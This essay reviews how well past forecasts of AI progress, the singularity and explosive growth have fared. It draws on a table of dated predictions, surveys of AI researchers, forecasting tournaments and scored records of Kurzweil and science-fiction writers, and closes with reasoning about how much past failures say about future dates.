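The sooner people might have to turn back, the more urgently they need to practise it, and writers have been naming dates for more than a century. Of the dates below, five have passed without the predicted event, nine are still open, and four aren't tied to any event that could be checked.

| Author | Written | Date claimed | What was to happen | Basis for the date | Position in December 2026 |
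|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 or about 2025 | Thought reaches its limit | Square-root rule for phases of history | Failed: discoveries continued after both dates |
| Turing | 1950 | About 2000 | A computer fools 30% of questioners for five minutes | Judgement | Failed: no program could do it by then |
| Turing | 1952 | 2052 at the earliest | A machine stands a chance with no questions barred | Judgement | Open: chatbots may already stand a chance |
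| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | November 2026, ± 5.5 years | Population becomes infinite | Curve fitted to population | Failed: there are about 8.3 billion people |
| Good | 1965 | By 2000 | An ultraintelligent machine | Judgement | Failed: none existed |
| Moravec | 1974 | About 1984 | A computer matches the brain | Estimate of the brain's computing power | Failed: nobody built one |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | Superhuman intelligence, then the end of the human era | Mostly the hardware trend | Open: the outer limit is four years away |
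| Moravec | 1995 | 2040 | Robots match people, then displace them | Hardware trend | Open: 14 years left |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2020s | A $1,000 computer matches the brain | Retina scaled up, price of computing | Open: hardware is within a factor of two |
| Hanson | 2000 | By about 2100 | The economy starts doubling within weeks | Two earlier jumps in growth | Open: no sign of it yet |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 and 2045 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | Hardware trend | Open: neither date has come |
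| Shalizi | 2010 | 1918 | Markets and bureaucracies take control | Checklist of features | Impossible to score: no measure of lost control |
| Lovelock | 2019 | 1712 and the 2010s | The age of human power begins, then that of electronic life | Energy use, AI milestones | Impossible to score: no agreed sign of electronic life |
| Roodman | 2020 | 2047 | World output becomes infinite | Growth curve with random shocks | Open: growth is far behind the curve |
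| Critch | 2024 | 2030–2040 | A point of no return | Personal estimate | Open: the period hasn't begun |
| Barnett | 2025 | 2045 (a 1 in 3 chance) | Wages fall too low to live on | Economic model and judgement | Open: 19 years left |
| Altman | 2025 | Already past | Humanity crosses an "event horizon" | Recent progress in AI | Impossible to score: names no power people lost |
| Huang and Brockman | 2026 | September 2026 | AGI arrives | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Impossible to score: no test |

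Three of the five failed predictions were about machines, and all three dates were too early. Turing's was the mildest failure, because chatbots can now do what he described, about 25 years late. Good gave his prediction only better-than-even odds, so its failure is weak evidence against his judgement.

Vinge's case is less clear. His main forecast was that people would have the *means* to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. No machine had surpassed people in general ability by then, so on the simplest reading the forecast failed. But if such a machine appears in 2028, his admirers can argue that the means existed on time. His outer limit of 2030 is a fairer test because he offered it as his margin of error. He also claimed that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, but he set no separate deadline for that.

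The heads of AI companies have set much tighter deadlines. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Amodei said a few weeks later that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Musk's deadline has passed, but he didn't say how to test his claim, so people can still argue about whether he was right. Amodei's prediction still has a year left to come true.

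### Public predictions since 1950

A few famous misses can't show how well people predict AI in general. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of it. The second is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. The data fit this one better, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The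 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all expect AI in twenty years, at most one group can be right. The repeated twenty-year forecast suggests that many forecasters choose a date that sounds reasonable. Twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it.

The database includes duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions that one person made within ten years. The research group AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a corrected version without these entries. People who publish a date may also be more excited about AI than their colleagues. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

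Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people learn to judge well by finding out quickly whether they were right, and someone predicting AI decades ahead can't. Predictions are also harder when progress depends on a new insight rather than steady work. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude found fourteen years later.

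### Scoring the futurists

Kurzweil has made enough predictions for others to score his record as a whole. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, took 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers marked them on a five-point scale from true to false, and 42% of the marks were "true" or "weakly true" while 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers was harsher, giving 30% of its marks to the two "true" categories and 57% to the two "false" ones. Kurzweil himself had counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%.

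Armstrong later recruited 34 volunteers to rate the accuracy of 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This time 52% of the ratings were plain "false", and ratings on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one. The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, all about lifelike virtual contact between people. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist. Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions did much worse than his ten-year ones, which is a reason to be more doubtful of distant dates.

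Holden Karnofsky took a more generous view of futurists in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked the group Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. He counted only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The last column below shows the results if every unclear case and near miss counts as wrong.

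| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Right, leaving out unclear cases | Right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs, but he wrongly predicted that cars would hover. Karnofsky thinks that getting almost half of such detailed predictions right is respectable for writers who put little effort into them. Asimov and Clarke did no worse on the predictions that Arb rated hardest, although Heinlein got only 1 of 17 right. Karnofsky argues that people should take recent forecasts of advanced AI at least as seriously, since far more work goes into them.

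Kurzweil's score depends heavily on how strict the marking is. Only four of the 59 predictions on one widely cited list came true as worded, or 7%, but his score on an overlapping set is as high as 86%. Vague predictions are easy to mark as true, and safe ones, such as the survival of an underclass, raise the score without showing any foresight.

Extra effort improves a forecast only if it goes into understanding the subject. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft's executives foresaw that the web browser could become a platform to rival Windows, because they knew the software business in detail. Futurists who applied one big idea to everything usually did badly. Karnofsky's evidence shows that people shouldn't dismiss long-range forecasts altogether. A one-in-three chance that a forecast is right is enough reason to prepare for a disaster, but not enough to rely on the predicted date.

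### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied. In his June 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their answers with what had happened. The predictions looked remarkably good at first. The researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and had named the right year for AI writing a good high-school history essay.

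Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and the researchers surveyed had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. They expected AI to take until 2027 to reach a standard of poker that it had already reached in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and passed five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

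Alexander suspects that many researchers had no worked-out view and gave a number of years that sounded sensible. Someone who always answers "six years" looks brilliant if the event happens six years after the first survey, and foolish if it happens just after the second. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

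The predicted date for human-level AI has been steadier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares their answer with those from other surveys, which used somewhat different definitions.

| Survey | Year by which AI has an even chance of reaching human level | Years ahead |
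|---|---|---|
| Four groups of AI experts, 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | About 32 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Panel of AI experts, 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

These groups have kept predicting dates near the middle of the century, so the predicted wait has shortened over time, even if individual forecasters may always say twenty years. The last figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It is the median date if most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% would push the date later, probably to between 2050 and 2065.

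None of these dates deserves much trust as a precise number. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. The answers also depended on the method of asking: researchers who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while those who estimated the chance for particular years gave answers that implied 34 years.

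### How far progress outran the forecasts

The largest errors have been in mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. If Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis counts, AI reached this point forty years before the first date and eleven before the second. It might not count by a strict standard, because Alpöge guided the early work. But even in 2023, solving a problem of this rank was one of the few tasks that researchers expected to be more than ten years away.

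People with a record of good forecasting did no better. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had excelled at predicting world events, answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of these questions had an answer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

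The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they had not underestimated technology in general. The typical expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million.

AI still outpaces some forecasts within weeks. In the spring of 2026, the institute's panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks, and experts expected that to rise to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that could complete 3.1-hour tasks.

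The forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* mostly moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. These shifts suggest that the dates depend a good deal on recent news.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Adams and von Foerster both extended a curve without establishing that its cause would last. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such a curve by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the curve would still have held. If parents had begun choosing smaller families fifty years earlier, population growth would have departed from von Foerster's curve before he could fit it. Armstrong and Sotala found that Hanson's sequence of growth stages conflicts with many plausible views of history, such as the view that the industrial revolution depended on luck. The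 steady improvement of computer chips did better on this test, because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

Extending a curve can still work well over short periods. In the 2022 tournament, a simple formula that continued the existing trend beat the typical individual forecaster. But those forecasts covered only two or three years, whereas Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045 was forty years beyond his data.

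Other dates move because the definition of the predicted event has changed. In 2020, Cotra used the computing power of the brain to estimate that "transformative" AI had an even chance of arriving by 2052. Two years later she moved the date to 2040. She had seen impressive new models and corrected some of her figures, but Alexander notes that she had also lowered her standard for what counts as transformative, so not all of the twelve-year shift reflects faster progress in AI.

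Forecasters also tend to assume that once a machine has an ability, society will change to match. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lets readers directly compare predictions of ability with predictions of social effect. It covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year ahead.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
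| Score on repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most tests of ability, but they predicted only about half the actual AI revenue and three times the actual public concern. They underestimated revenue even though they were unusually interested in AI and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. The social effects of AI can therefore be larger or smaller than forecasters expect.

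### What a failed date proves about the next one

These misses do not show that the next date will be wrong too. In the 1820s, for example, opponents of the railway between Liverpool and Manchester warned that horses would die out and that farmers would have nobody to buy their oats. Horse numbers rose instead. A sceptic in 1900 could have pointed to about seventy-five years of false alarms, but by 1960 tractors had replaced most of America's farm horses.

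The sceptic would have been right that the early warnings were mistaken, but wrong to conclude that the horse was safe. Those warnings failed because trains could go only where there were rails, a limit that did not apply to engines that could cross a field. To judge whether the next warning was false, the sceptic needed to examine the new engines rather than rely on the failure of earlier warnings.

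An event that happens only once has no precedent, and neither does something impossible, such as perpetual motion. We therefore can't conclude from the lack of precedent alone that an event will never happen. Someone who predicts it "within twenty years" every year, whatever the evidence, gives no information about when it will come, so his prediction is not evidence for or against its happening in that time.

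A long wait does count for something. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past frequency, gives a rough idea of how much. If something has not happened in n years, the chance that it will happen in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

In 1970, twenty years after Turing's paper on machine intelligence, the rule would have given human-level AI a 20 in 41 chance, or 49%, of arriving within twenty years. Now, after 76 years without it, the chance of it arriving within the next twenty years is 20 in 97, or 21%. The long wait has cut the estimate by more than half, but it is still far from zero. The rule doesn't factor in what machines can do, so it is a starting point for someone who knows nothing else.

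Past failures count most against a new date reached by the same method, so another curve fitted to world population deserves little trust. They count less against a forecast based on something that has changed since, as the tractor changed the outlook for horses. The price of hardware was an obstacle to Moravec's early dates but no longer is. A sceptic who cites those dates has to name an obstacle that remains, such as the poor judgement that AI models showed in Epoch's research experiment.

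Good and the young Moravec named dates that were too early, but the researchers of 2022 mostly named dates that were too late. Adding ten years to every forecast to correct for hype would have made the 2022 forecasts less accurate. Alexander complains that people treat uncertainty as a reason to move a date only in the direction they already favour.

Picking out the best forecasters doesn't solve the problem yet, because in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks to humanity. Until more long-range questions have answers, the poor record is a reason to widen the range around a date rather than to move it. If experts say 2050, people should plan for the possibility of both 2030 and 2100.
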